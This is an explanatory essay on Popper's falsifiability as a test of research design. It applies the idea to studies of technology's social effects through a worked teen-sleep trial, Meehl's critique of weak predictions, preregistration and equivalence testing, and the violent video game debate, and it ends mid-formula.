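# Popper's falsifiability as a test of research design, and its use on studies of technology's social effects

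## What Popper's test asks of a theory and of a study

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) proposed falsifiability in the 1930s as a way to distinguish the claims of empirical science from other claims, and many working scientists have since adopted it as a standard. Critics now also apply it to single studies, including studies of what social media does to teenagers or what artificial intelligence does to jobs. Critics who call such a study unfalsifiable may mean that its hypothesis is too vague for any observation to contradict, that the researchers would explain away any result they disliked, or that they designed the study so that it could come out only one way. Popper wrote at length about the first two problems but much less about the design of single studies, so applying his test to single studies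 requires further argument.

### Laws that an observation can contradict

Nobody can prove the general law "all swans are white" by observing white swans, because the next swan may be black, but a single black swan refutes it. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his main work on scientific method, Popper called this an asymmetry between verifying and falsifying. The refutation follows by modus tollens: if the law is true, there are no black swans; here is a black swan; therefore the law is false. Because of this asymmetry, Popper proposed to count a set of statements as empirical only if experience could refute it. "It will rain here tomorrow" meets this test, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" fails because it is true whatever the weather.

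Popper offered falsifiability as a convention, which people could accept or reject depending on what they wanted from science. He did not think unfalsifiable claims were worthless, since speculation about atoms, for example, had helped physics advance.

Strictly speaking, a law is contradicted by another statement, one reporting that a certain thing is at a certain place at a certain time. Popper called these basic statements. In *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1996; introduction dated 1982), he gave the example of a black swan in front of a particular statue in a Vienna park between ten and eleven on the morning of 16 May 1934. Although there was no such swan, the law that all swans are white is falsifiable because the statement conflicts with it and describes something a person could have seen.

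Some claims are compatible with any observation. Someone who holds that all human action is selfish can suppose a hidden selfish motive behind any generous act a critic brings up. Claims that something exists, with no limit on where or when, can't be refuted either. Popper's example was the claim that there is a ceremony that makes the devil appear if someone performs it exactly right. If nothing appears, the performer may have left out a detail. Many worries about technology take this form. "Social media harms some children" may be true, and one well-documented case would establish it, but no number of unharmed children could refute it. A testable version would have to specify which children, what harm and how much.

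A claim can be falsifiable without ever being falsified. Einstein made it a principle that a body's resistance to acceleration equals its response to gravity, and the principle has survived physicists' repeated attempts to find a difference between the two. A theory also remains scientific after it is falsified, as Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom has. An unfalsifiable claim is one that no possible observation could refute, so calling a claim unfalsifiable does not mean that it is false.

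Before a black swan can refute the claim that all swans are white, researchers have to decide that it was really there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts that Popper compared this decision to a jury's verdict, in that researchers accept a statement of fact by an agreed procedure and can reconsider it later. In Popper's *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), a theory counts as falsified only when researchers have found a reproducible effect that conflicts with it, so one odd sighting is not enough.

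### Adler's explanations and Einstein's prediction

Popper traced falsifiability to Vienna in 1919. In *Science* (Popper, 1957), the printed version of a lecture about his own work, he recalled describing a child's case to Alfred Adler, who had founded a school of psychology around feelings of inferiority. The case did not seem to Popper to fit Adler's theory, but Adler immediately explained it by inferiority feelings, without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that it had presumably now become thousand-and-one-fold.

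The point of the joke is that Adler interpreted each case using his theory and then counted it as further evidence for the theory. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. An Adlerian could say that the first man needed to prove he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. If the theory fits both men equally well, neither is evidence for it.

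Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that light from distant stars bends as it passes the sun, so stars near the sun's edge should look slightly displaced. Astronomers could check this by photographing the stars during an eclipse and comparing the picture with one of the same stars at night, as Arthur Eddington's expedition did in 1919. If they had found no displacement, that would have been strong evidence against the theory. Popper added in a footnote that older physics, on a certain assumption about light, could account for about half of the effect. Much of the risk of refutation therefore came from the predicted size. The same is true of most predictions about people, where predicting "some effect" is much safer than predicting an effect of a stated size.

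He concluded from this contrast that a confirming result should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that could well have failed. He also thought that researchers must settle beforehand which observations would refute the theory. Astrologers avoid the risk by making vague predictions. Marx's followers, in his telling, first made testable predictions about the coming revolution, saw them fail, and then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence until the two agreed.

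Popper may have been unfair to psychoanalysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed to a passage in which Sigmund Freud said that phobias in people with normal sex lives would refute his account of anxiety. Grünbaum also argued that if repressed homosexuality causes paranoia, as Freud held, paranoia should become rarer where society stops punishing same-sex relationships. He concluded that Freud's theory was testable but poorly supported, since analysts can plant in their patients the responses they then report. Grünbaum accepted falsifiability as the standard but objected that Popper had not read Freud closely enough. Anyone whose work a critic calls unfalsifiable can raise the same objection, because the charge is partly a claim about what the proponents have committed themselves to, and the critic has to check what they wrote.

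### When a prediction fails, what has failed?

Refutation is usually more complicated than the eclipse example suggests. Suppose researchers hold hypothesis H, that phone notifications at night shorten teenagers' sleep. They recruit 400 teenagers and randomly assign half of them to use an app that silences notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. All 400 wear wristbands that record their sleep. The researchers' prediction, O, is that after four weeks the group with silenced phones will be sleeping an average of 15 minutes longer per night than the other group.

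H does not imply O by itself. The researchers also rely on auxiliary assumptions:

- A₁: the wristbands measure sleep well enough.
- A₂: the teenagers left the app running.
- A₃: the other group's phones kept buzzing as before. (This could fail through what researchers call a spillover, if friends with silenced phones also send fewer late messages.)
- A₄: four weeks is long enough for sleep to change.
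- A₅: night-time notifications are frequent enough to cost about 15 minutes in the first place.

Now suppose the difference turns out to be one minute. Leaving aside for a moment the role of chance, the logic runs:

(H and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) implies O.
O is false.
Therefore (H and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) is false.

The last line means only that at least one item in the bracket is false. That item may be H, or it may be the assumption that the teenagers kept the app, which would be false if half of them deleted it on the second night.

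Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem. The French physicist Pierre Duhem stated it for physics in the early twentieth century. *Five Duhemian Theses* (1975) quotes a passage in which he wrote that a physicist can only test a whole group of hypotheses, and that a failed experiment "does not designate which one should be changed". The American philosopher W. V. Quine later made a broader claim about knowledge in general. Gillies explains how the two theses differ and suggests keeping the joint name for a thesis that combines elements of both.

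Duhem showed that an experiment does not identify which assumption is false. People often take him to have also shown that a researcher can always save H by changing something else, but this does not follow. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argued that Grünbaum and others had wrongly read this second claim into Duhem. In the sleep study, if the app's logs show that it ran every night and a laboratory has checked the wristbands, a researcher can't easily save H by rejecting A₁ or A₂.

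Causal claims are also harder to falsify than general statements. Rubin (2023), in *The Replication Crisis is Less of a "Crisis" in the Lakatosian Approach*, compares "all swans are white" with "being a swan causes whiteness". A black swan contradicts the general statement but not the causal one, because some other cause, perhaps an unusual gene, may have overridden the usual effect. A causal claim holds only "other things being equal", and nobody can list all the other things. Researchers can agree to treat that clause as true during a test, so that a failed prediction counts against the causal claim alone. Rubin thinks this is unrealistic and inconsistent, since the same researchers will go back to doubting the clause afterwards. He quotes the psychologist Paul Meehl, who observed that the clause could be literally acceptable in most psychological research only if every other branch of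 psychology were already finished.

Rubin's argument seems logically right, but random assignment takes away much of its force in an experiment. Exams, illness and noisy neighbours affect both groups about equally, so the researchers do not need to list them. They still need to consider causes that the treatment itself sets off, such as bored teenagers starting to play games at midnight, and conditions that change how well the treatment works. Without random assignment, the list of "other things" is as long as Rubin fears.

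### Popper's rules and Lakatos's revision

Popper conceded early on that one can always evade a falsification by adding an assumption or changing a definition, and that a person who simply refuses to accept any unwelcome observation commits no logical error. He later complained that "an entire literature" rested on confusing two senses of "falsifiable". His technical sense describes a logical relation between a theory and possible observations. The other sense would require that someone could prove the theory false beyond all dispute, which he had never thought possible for any empirical theory.

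Popper's answer was to add rules of conduct to the logic. He compared them to the rules of chess, which define the game but cannot be derived from logic. The highest rule is that no other rule may protect a statement from falsification. He listed the usual ways of saving a theory from a bad result: adding an assumption for that purpose, redefining a term, doubting the experimenter, and saying that a cleverer theorist will eventually sort it out. He thought that sociologists and psychologists needed the warning more than physicists did. Someone who responds to a black swan by saying that swans are white by definition has redefined a term. To prevent this, Popper wanted anyone who calls a theory scientific to say what would make them give it up.

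The rule for new assumptions is the most useful of these for judging studies. Researchers may add an assumption after a failed prediction if it makes the whole theory more testable. If it only restores agreement with the data, it is an ad hoc change. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes Popper's favourite example of an acceptable addition. In the nineteenth century, Uranus departed from the path that Newton's laws implied. Astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. From that they calculated where to look, and in 1846 they found Neptune.

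The researchers in the sleep study could likewise propose that the effect failed to appear because teenagers switched the app off. This implies a new prediction, that the gain should appear among teenagers who cannot switch it off, and a second trial could show it to be wrong. If the researchers instead said that quiet nights improved sleep in some deeper way that wristbands do not detect, and proposed no other measure, they would rescue H without making a new testable claim. Popper did allow small, harmless excuses, such as attributing a single unrepeatable reading to error. A faulty batch of wristbands would similarly be a good reason to run the study again.

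Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who worked at the London School of Economics, thought that even these rules relied too heavily on a single test. He argued that nobody would have abandoned Newton's theory if the astronomer Johann Galle had looked through the telescope and seen no planet. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the argument, astronomers would have blamed the atmosphere, or a belt of asteroids that hid the planet. Lakatos believed that all great theories have unexplained failures. The LSE's *Science and Pseudoscience*, which introduces a talk of his, quotes the phrase "an ocean of counterexamples".

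Lakatos changed Popper's test to apply to a research programme, meaning a series of theories that share a core which researchers refuse to give up, along with outer assumptions that they revise as results come in. A programme is progressive if the revisions keep leading to new predictions and at least some of those come true. It is degenerating if the revisions only account for results that are already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* calls this change a radical revision of Popper's criterion.

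Popper and Lakatos both condemn a revision that leads to no new prediction. In practice they disagree mainly about when to pass judgement. Popper would judge the sleep researchers' revision after the first trial, while Lakatos would let them carry on and judge their record after several. Lakatos's approach is fairer to a young hypothesis and fits how scientists behave, but it sets no definite point at which the researchers have to stop, which is a weakness if a parliament is waiting for the answer.

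### Claims about averages

Most claims about what a technology does to people are statistical, so chance affects how they can be tested. Suppose the researchers' estimate has a standard error of 6 minutes, which measures how far luck in who ended up in which group would typically shift the result. If silencing phones really adds 15 minutes on average, about one such study in a hundred will still show a gain of one minute or less. A result of one minute therefore doesn't contradict the 15-minute claim in the way that a black swan contradicts the law that all swans are white. No result would, because even a loss of an hour would be extremely improbable rather than impossible.

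Physicists also have to decide whether to reject a theory when a result is very unlikely under it but still possible. In the early twentieth century, Ernest Rutherford accepted a model of the atom in which positive charge is spread thinly throughout. His students Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden then fired small, fast alpha particles at gold leaf, and about one in twenty thousand bounced back. Popper pointed out that this result was astonishing under the old model but not logically impossible. Rutherford and Bohr decided to treat the model as falsified and look for a better one. Popper likewise said that deciding when to accept or reject probability statements is a problem for the rules of method, since logic alone cannot solve it.

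A statistical hypothesis thus becomes testable when researchers adopt a decision rule. The sleep researchers might agree in advance to count the 15-minute claim as refuted if the measured gain is under 5 minutes. With a standard error of 6 minutes, they would then wrongly reject a true gain of 15 minutes about one time in twenty. If the true gain were zero, they would reject the claim about four times in five. A lower cut-off would make wrongful rejection rarer but would also reject fewer false claims.

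Lakatos objected that a theory scientists have "falsified" by decision may still be true, so they could throw out true theories and keep false ones. That is possible, but a stated rule for when to reject a theory at least lets everyone see how often to expect such errors. Preregistration, severe tests and equivalence tests are attempts to make such rules explicit and hard to evade.

### What Popper expected of social science

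Popper did not think social scientists could forecast history. Astronomers can predict eclipses years ahead because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, but modern society is not isolated and does not repeat itself. He therefore separated conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will follow") from prophecies ("Y will happen"), and laws from trends. The second distinction matters because a trend depends on the conditions that produced it and can reverse when they change, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. "Teenagers have slept less every year since smartphones arrived" would be a trend, which would need an explanation and would not support a forecast. "If teenagers silence their phones at night, they will sleep longer" is a conditional prediction that a study can test.

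Popper also argued that the course of history depends partly on what people will come to know, and that nobody can know now what people will discover later. If that is right, long-range forecasts about the social effects of inventions that do not exist yet have no scientific basis. The philosopher Richard Hudelson argued that Popper's wider case did not prove that laws of social development are impossible.

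Popper recommended that governments make reforms in small steps, which he called piecemeal social engineering. Officials change one thing at a time, with one stated goal, so that they can notice unintended harm and correct it. He saw this as the political counterpart of testing a theory. A boarding school that silences phones in one house but not in another can learn something by comparing the two. If it changes its rules on bedtimes, homework, meals and phones in the same week, it will find it much harder to tell which change caused any effect.

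People, unlike planets, also react to predictions. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts the "Oedipus effect", after the prophecy that led to Oedipus's tragedy. Teenagers who hear that quiet phones improve sleep may start going to bed earlier, and researchers will then attribute to the app an effect that the announcement caused.

Popper proposed a method for explaining what people do, called situational analysis, which has almost no parallel in physics. The researcher describes the situation a typical person faces, including physical obstacles, social rules, and the person's aims and beliefs, and then asks what it would make sense for that person to do. *Popperian Situational Analysis*, the first chapter of *Karl Popper and the Social Sciences*, repeats his example of a man named Richard crossing a road. The model includes cars, traffic lights, the rules of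 the road and what Richard knows of them, but not the opera he is humming.

To explain what people do, the model also has to assume that they act sensibly given their situation as they see it. Popper admitted that this "rationality principle" is almost empty, and he advised researchers to keep it even when someone seems to behave irrationally, because looking for a reason often reveals a feature of the situation that they had missed. This looks a lot like the protection from refutation that he forbade elsewhere. The best defence is that researchers test their description of the situation instead of the principle. If Richard walked into traffic because he misread the signal, he should wait once someone explains it to him, and if he does not, the description was wrong. *Popperian Situational Analysis* concedes that models like this have many exceptions, hold only for a particular time and culture,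 and never give precise predictions.

### From theories to studies

Popper's test applies to statements, whereas a study is a procedure that ends in a report of what happened. The study contributes basic statements to Popper's scheme, the kind that can contradict a theory. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a study could have produced a result that counts against the claim it is used to support, but not whether the study itself is falsifiable in the way a theory is.

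A study may be a poor test of a claim even when the claim itself is falsifiable. Suppose researchers interview only teenagers who have come to a clinic because they blame their phones for poor sleep. The hypothesis about notifications has many potential falsifiers, but these interviews are very unlikely to produce one. A small sample can also weaken a test. If the trial had 30 teenagers instead of 400, with the same spread in how long they sleep, the standard error would be about 22 minutes. Roughly a quarter of such studies would then measure a gain of one minute or less even if the true gain were 15 minutes, so that result would hardly count against the claim.

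The answer also depends on which claim is being tested. The trial of 400 teenagers could count against the claim that silencing notifications for four weeks adds 15 minutes of sleep. Whatever its result, it would provide almost no evidence for or against the claim that phones have damaged a generation. A critic can fairly call the trial unfalsifiable because of the larger claim only if the researchers present the trial as support for that claim.

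Plenty of good research does not test a causal hypothesis. A survey might find that 70 percent of teenagers sleep with a phone within reach. A better sample could show that this figure is wrong, and a descriptive study doesn't have to be falsifiable in any other way. But citing the figure to show that phones reduce teenagers' sleep is a problem, because a result of 40 or 90 percent would also have been consistent with that claim.

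Popper's criterion also doesn't count against exploratory studies, in which researchers look for patterns without a fixed hypothesis, as long as nobody treats them as tests. Popper separated the invention of a hypothesis from its examination and thought that how people come by their ideas was not a question for logic. A hypothesis can come from a dream or from a large data set. But if researchers compare two groups on 40 unrelated outcomes and the groups don't really differ, they should still expect to find about two differences large enough that each would arise by chance only one time in twenty. If they pick out those two because they are large, they can't use the same data to confirm them, since that would repeat Adler's mistake with his thousand-and-first case. They need new data that could contradict the hypothesis.

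Qualitative research, such as long interviews or months of observation, seldom produces a number that could fall below a cut-off, and it does not need to. One careful interview can establish that a certain kind of experience exists. It can also refute a sweeping claim, such as that teenagers leave their phones on at night only because the apps are designed to hook them. Popper's demand still applies, in a looser form, when researchers offer an interpretation. Suppose they conclude that teenagers keep their phones on out of duty to friends who might need them. They should then be able to say which teenagers they would expect to switch off, perhaps those whose close friends all live with them, and interview some of them. If those teenagers also leave their phones on, that counts against the interpretation. If the researchers would have taken any answer, even a flat denial, as a sign of duty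 to friends, the interviews are no evidence for it.

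## How a study fixes its prediction and its failure condition in advance

### Why "some effect" is a safe prediction

A quantitative study can protect its hypothesis from refutation by predicting "some effect" without stating its size. The psychologist Paul Meehl criticized this practice for more than twenty years. Most theories in the softer areas of psychology predicted only that two groups would differ or that two measurements would correlate. Researchers counted a theory as supported if they found a statistically significant result, usually one that chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty. Meehl objected that in data about people, almost everything correlates at least slightly with almost everything else. A researcher with enough data will therefore find "some effect" whether or not the theory is any good.

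In 1966 the University of Minnesota gave 57,000 high-school seniors a questionnaire about their families, hobbies, religion and plans. *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (Meehl, 1990) reports that when Meehl and his colleague David Lykken compared 15 of the variables with one another, all 105 pairs showed a statistically significant relationship. Baptist pupils were more likely than Lutherans to enjoy dancing (83 percent against 68), and only children were nearly twice as likely to be Presbyterian as Baptist. In a sample that large, these differences aren't due to chance. Their causes are tangled and mostly unknown, and Meehl called this background of real relationships the "crud factor". Anyone who had picked a theory at random and tested it on these pupils would have had a good chance of "confirming" it.

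Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, showed that when a theory predicts only which of two groups will score higher, better data make it easier for a worthless theory to pass. He imagined drawing a theory from one urn and an unrelated experiment from another, then guessing which of the experiment's two groups will score higher. Because the groups nearly always differ a little, the guess is right half the time. In a small, noisy study the researchers will often miss the difference, and the worthless theory will fail. With more people and better instruments they miss fewer differences, so the theory's chance of success climbs towards one half. Meehl compared this success to that of a forecaster who predicts rain for 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April. In physics, better instruments make the test harder, because theories usually predict a number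 and greater precision narrows the range of readings that fit it. Meehl's point about better data is easy to overlook. *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, reports that its writer had not noticed it before, although Meehl had put it in italics in his first paragraph.

In the 1990 paper, Meehl supposed that any two variables in some field have an average correlation of 0.30. (A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two measurements don't tend to rise or fall together.) A researcher who compares two groups of about 37 people, a typical size in the journals Meehl looked through, would then find a significant difference in the guessed direction about one time in three, even with a theory that has nothing to do with the facts. Meehl admitted that nobody knew the true average. Some of the high correlations he cited were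 between scales of the same questionnaire, which can agree partly because people have habitual ways of answering questionnaires, so one in three may be too high for measures of different kinds. But large surveys have the same problem even when correlations are much weaker, because with 10,000 people a correlation of 0.02 is statistically significant.

Random assignment removes most of what Meehl called crud, the correlations that exist between almost any two traits. In 1967 he thought his argument still held for experiments in a weaker form, because almost anything done to people, even letting them miss a meal, might slightly change how they perform a task. By 1990 he exempted experiments unless the conclusion depended on comparing kinds of people, such as introverts and extraverts. Lykken and several graduate students thought he was conceding too much. His objection therefore applies in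 full to a survey in which heavy phone users sleep less, and much less to a trial in which researchers silence phones at random. But even in a trial, researchers with enough participants could detect a gain of one minute and call it a success if they had predicted only "longer sleep".

Meehl's remedy was to press theorists for a number. A theorist who doesn't know how strongly two traits should correlate may still be willing to say that anything under 0.35 would be hard to reconcile with the theory. A lower correlation then counts as a refutation, and a higher one becomes meaningful. Meehl added that the study has to be large enough to give a dependable answer. He compared a study with only a 60 percent chance of detecting the predicted correlation to a chemist's jar of litmus papers in which 40 percent are the wrong kind. He had already written in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*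 (1978) that without such commitments, nobody refutes or establishes theories, and they fade away as people lose interest. Serlin and Lapsley responded in *Rationality in Psychological Research* with a "good-enough principle", under which researchers decide beforehand how close to the prediction a result has to come.

### Writing a preregistration that can fail

Researchers can now put such a commitment into a preregistration, a dated public record of their hypotheses, measures and analyses that they make before seeing the data. Suppose the sleep study's team preregisters a larger trial. "Notifications at night shorten teenagers' sleep" is too vague to test, so the team predicts that silencing notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. for four weeks will add at least 12 minutes a night to the sleep of 13- to 15-year-olds who own a phone.

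They then have to define the target quantity, which means specifying whom the effect is on, what it is compared with, and over what period. The 12 minutes could refer to everyone who receives the app or only to those who keep it running. If half the teenagers delete it on the second night and gain nothing, while the other half gain 14 minutes, the average gain among all of them is 7 minutes. The claim fails on the first definition and passes on the second, so researchers who choose after seeing the data can pick the one they prefer. They also have to decide how to handle spillovers, which they might limit by assigning whole year groups at random, so that most friends end up in the same arm of the trial.

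A plan to measure "sleep, by wristband" also leaves open whether the team will count all nights or only school nights, whether it will use the whole four weeks or only the last, and whether it will drop or estimate a night when the battery died. The team needs to settle these choices in advance, name one main outcome, and specify the statistical model and the grounds for excluding participants. If it instead tested three unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, and reported whichever one showed an effect, the chance of at least one false positive for an app with no effect would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent.

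The 12 minutes in the claim is the smallest effect of interest, the smallest that would matter in practice or to the theory. No statistical formula can supply this number, so the team might ask parents how much extra sleep would justify the arguments, or find out how much makes a measurable difference to attention in class. People may reasonably disagree about the answer. If the standard deviation of teenagers' sleep, a measure of how much it varies between them, is an hour, 12 minutes is 0.20 standard deviations.

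This number also determines how many teenagers the team needs. With 200 in each arm, as in the original trial, the team would reject the 12-minute claim only about 64 percent of the time if the app did nothing. With 430 in each arm, it would reject the claim 90 percent of the time, provided it assigned teenagers individually. The plan also needs a stopping rule. If the team tested the data after each fifth of the sample and stopped at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm would rise from 5 percent to about 14 percent.

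Finally, the team writes down what it will conclude from each possible result. The table below uses the 90 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| 90 percent interval for the gain in sleep | What the team will conclude |
|---|---|
| Entirely above 12 minutes | The claim passes |
| Entirely above zero, but includes 12 minutes | The app helps, but perhaps not enough to matter |
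| Entirely below 12 minutes | The claim fails, even if the gain is above zero |
| Includes both zero and 12 minutes | No verdict |

The third row is the failure condition, which many preregistrations lack. In these, the researchers fix the analysis in detail and state that a significant result will count as support, but they do not commit to any conclusion if the result is not significant. They can then call the trial inconclusive, blame the wristbands or turn to a subgroup without departing from the plan. Such a plan still limits how far they can search for a pleasing result, but it does not specify what result would change their minds.

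Registered Reports discourage vague plans because the journal's reviewers assess the plan before the results exist, while the researchers can still change it. The editors then accept the paper in principle, whatever the outcome. In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared a sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 Registered Reports. Of the ordinary papers, 96 percent reported support for the first hypothesis they tested, compared with 44 percent of the Registered Reports. Psychologists are unlikely to guess right 96 percent of the time, so selective publication or flexible analysis must explain part of the gap. Researchers may also choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they already doubt, for example when they repeat someone else's surprising experiment, and this could explain some of the gap too.

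### Ruling out effects that would matter

A non-significant result does not show that an effect is absent, least of all in a small sample. To show that an effect is too small to matter, researchers need an equivalence test. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. Let d be the observed difference between the arms in standard deviations, SE its standard error and Δ the smallest effect of interest. The researchers calculate:

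t₁ = (d + Δ) / SE
t₂ = (d − Δ) / SE

In a large sample, a t₁ above 1.645 rules out true effects of −Δ or lower, and a t₂ below −1.645 rules out true effects of Δ or higher, each with a 5 percent risk of error. If both hold, the researchers conclude that any true effect is smaller than Δ in either direction. They can also check whether the 90 percent interval, d ± 1.645 × SE, lies entirely between −Δ and Δ, which is equivalent. Only t₂ matters for the claim that the app adds at least 12 minutes, because t₁ tests whether teenagers lose 12 minutes or more.

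Suppose the team recruits 2,000 teenagers per arm, in year groups of 100, and finds d = 0.03, a gain of about two minutes. If they had assigned teenagers one by one, the standard error would be √(2/2,000), or 0.032. But pupils in the same year group share homework and exam dates, so their sleep is somewhat alike. Suppose the intraclass correlation is 0.02, meaning that 2 percent of the variation in sleep lies between year groups. This multiplies the squared standard error by 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.02 = 2.98, and the standard error becomes about 0.055. In effect, the 2,000 pupils provide as much information as about 670 whom the team had assigned singly. The tests then give:

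t₁ = (0.03 + 0.20) / 0.055 ≈ 4.2
t₂ = (0.03 − 0.20) / 0.055 ≈ −3.1

Both pass. The 90 percent interval is −0.06 to 0.12, or a loss of about 4 minutes to a gain of about 7. The team can therefore rule out effects of 0.20, and the claim fails.

Suppose another team finds the same d = 0.03 with only 27 teenagers per arm, assigned individually. Their standard error is about 0.27, so t₁ is about 0.8 and t₂ about −0.6. The interval runs from −0.42 to 0.48, or from a loss of 25 minutes to a gain of 29, which is too wide to rule out any effect of interest. Both teams would still report "no significant effect" on an ordinary significance test.

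The smaller team could have foreseen this. Their interval is 0.90 wide, and the zone between −0.20 and 0.20 is only 0.40 wide, so the interval could not have fit inside the zone whatever the result. They could have rejected the 12-minute claim only if the app had appeared to reduce teenagers' sleep by about 15 minutes a night. A failure condition is of little use if researchers have almost no chance of meeting it when their hypothesis is false.

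The verdict also depends on Δ. If the larger team had chosen 0.10, or 6 minutes, they could not have ruled out an effect of that size, because their interval extends to 0.12. Someone who thinks 6 extra minutes are worth having can accept the trial's result and still believe in the app. That position is fair if they stated it beforehand, but it looks more like an ad hoc change if they had predicted 12 minutes.

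### The dispute over violent video games

Researchers have argued for decades about whether violent video games make players more aggressive. Many of their laboratory experiments use the competitive reaction time task. The participant races an unseen, fictitious opponent to press a button, and chooses the volume and duration of the noise blast the opponent will hear after losing. Louder or longer blasts count as more aggressive. Researchers can score the task by volume, duration or some combination of the two, using all the rounds or only the first.

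*Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior* (Elson, Mohseni and colleagues, 2014) counted at least 13 methods of scoring the noise blasts in the CRTT. The published methods gave widely different effect sizes and significance levels when applied to data from three studies. *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2019) cited a count of more than 155 methods across more than 125 papers. If there were no real effect and 13 scores were independent, a researcher who tested each at the 5 percent significance level would have a 49 percent chance of at least one false positive. Scores from the same noise blasts overlap, so the true figure is lower, but readers who see one score can't tell how many the researchers tried.

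Defenders of the task reply that its flexibility is useful because researchers need different versions to test different hypotheses (*The competitive reaction time task*, 2019). *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms* (2019) reports that the task's relationships with personality traits vary only slightly with the scoring. This supports the task as a measure of aggression, but briefly playing a game may have a much smaller effect than having an aggressive personality, and a slight change in scoring can determine whether a small effect is statistically significant. In *Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression* (2021), Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues proposed a scoring method derived from data. Researchers can remove most of the problem by naming any one scoring method in advance.

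Surveys have the same weakness. Przybylski and Weinstein describe how researchers used one data set from Singapore for three papers and built their measure of violent play from different questions each time. They wrote their own study as a Registered Report to rule this out. In March 2018 they surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and a parent or other carer of each. The teenagers named up to three games they had played most in the past month and said how long they played each one. A coder who did not know the study's purpose checked whether each game carried the official European badge for violent content. The carers rated the teenagers' aggressive behaviour, such as fighting and bullying, so teenagers who exaggerate everything could not create a correlation by themselves.

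The two researchers also specified an effect size in advance. An earlier meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, had put the correlation between violent games and aggression at 0.21. They calculated that they needed 443 teenagers for a 99 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, and recruited more than twice as many. After adjusting for gender and for how aggressive the teenagers said they were by temperament, they found a correlation of 0.01, with a 95 percent interval from −0.08 to 0.10. (Their text and their table give different p-values for the main test, 0.402 and 0.688, but neither is close to significance.) The result clearly contradicts a correlation of 0.21 but does not rule out one of 0.08.

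The adjustment for temperament is open to dispute. Some researchers think that violent games gradually make players more aggressive. If so, adjusting for an aggressive temperament removes part of the effect being measured. If aggressive teenagers instead prefer violent games, as other research suggests, the adjustment is correct. A survey at a single point in time can't show which explanation is right. But even before any adjustment, the correlation was only 0.08, which is too low to support the earlier estimate.

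Przybylski and Weinstein also found that carers reported more aggressive behaviour in teenagers who agreed that they "spend a lot of time playing video games", with a correlation of 0.25. They say they might have been tempted to make this their main finding if they had not put a plan on record. Meehl warned about this kind of correlation, which could arise from any number of differences between families.

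Other researchers argue that games have a small effect that builds up over time. Prescott, Sargent and Hull, in *Metaanalysis of the relationship between violent video game play and physical aggression*, combined 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people for three months to four years. Those who played more violent games were slightly more physically aggressive later, even after adjustment for their initial aggression. The standardised effect, on a scale similar to a correlation, was 0.113, with a 95 percent interval from 0.098 to 0.128. Hull called the association with later aggression clear in Dartmouth's *Analysis Links Violent Video Games to Increased Aggression* (2018).

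The psychologist Christopher Ferguson told Scientific American that the researchers "don't find much" and "just try to make it sound like they do". The researchers' estimate fell to 0.08 when they took more factors into account, which corresponds to less than 1 percent of the variation in aggression. In 2020 Ferguson and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of long-term studies, *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*. They had preregistered a correlation of 0.10 as the smallest that would matter in practice, and their estimate fell below it. They added, much as Meehl would have, that almost everything is statistically significant in very large analyses.

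The two camps roughly agree on the size of the association, at around 0.1 or a little less, and disagree mainly about whether that is large enough to matter. Ferguson's team was right to fix a cut-off in advance, but Hull's team never agreed to it and so isn't bound by it. A small average effect may matter when millions of children play, as Przybylski and Weinstein acknowledge. To make progress, the two sides would have to agree on what a correlation of 0.10 means in, say, extra fights per hundred children, and how many extra fights would be too many. They would also have to establish whether the games cause the later aggression, which following the same children for longer can't do by itself.

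*The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* offers a different defence, that some studies are bound to find nothing because the typical effect is not large. This is true, but researchers who use this defence can explain away every null result unless they name an effect size, which makes it testable. If the true correlation is 0.10, for instance, nearly nine in ten surveys of 1,000 people should find a significant result. If far more than one in ten did not, that would count against the claim.

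### Severe tests, and Rubin's case against preregistration

Several defenders of preregistration now justify it with an idea from the American philosopher Deborah Mayo. On her account, a claim has passed a severe test if it would very probably have failed, or done worse, had it been false. In the larger of the two sleep trials, the claim that the app adds less than 12 minutes passed such a test. If the claim were false and the true gain were exactly 12 minutes, the team would have had about a 99.9 percent chance of measuring a gain of more than the two minutes they found. For the team with 27 teenagers per arm, the figure is only about 73 percent, so their result is weak evidence for the same claim.

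A test is less severe when researchers try many outcomes and report only the one that supported their hypothesis, because a false hypothesis then has many chances to pass. Preregistration lets readers compare what the researchers planned with what they did. Lakens has argued on this basis that the purpose of preregistration is to help others judge how severe a test was.

Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity*, accepts this for Mayo's kind of severity, as long as researchers follow the plan exactly, but not for Popper's. Popper measured severity as a ratio:

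severity = p(e, given h and b) / p(e, given b)

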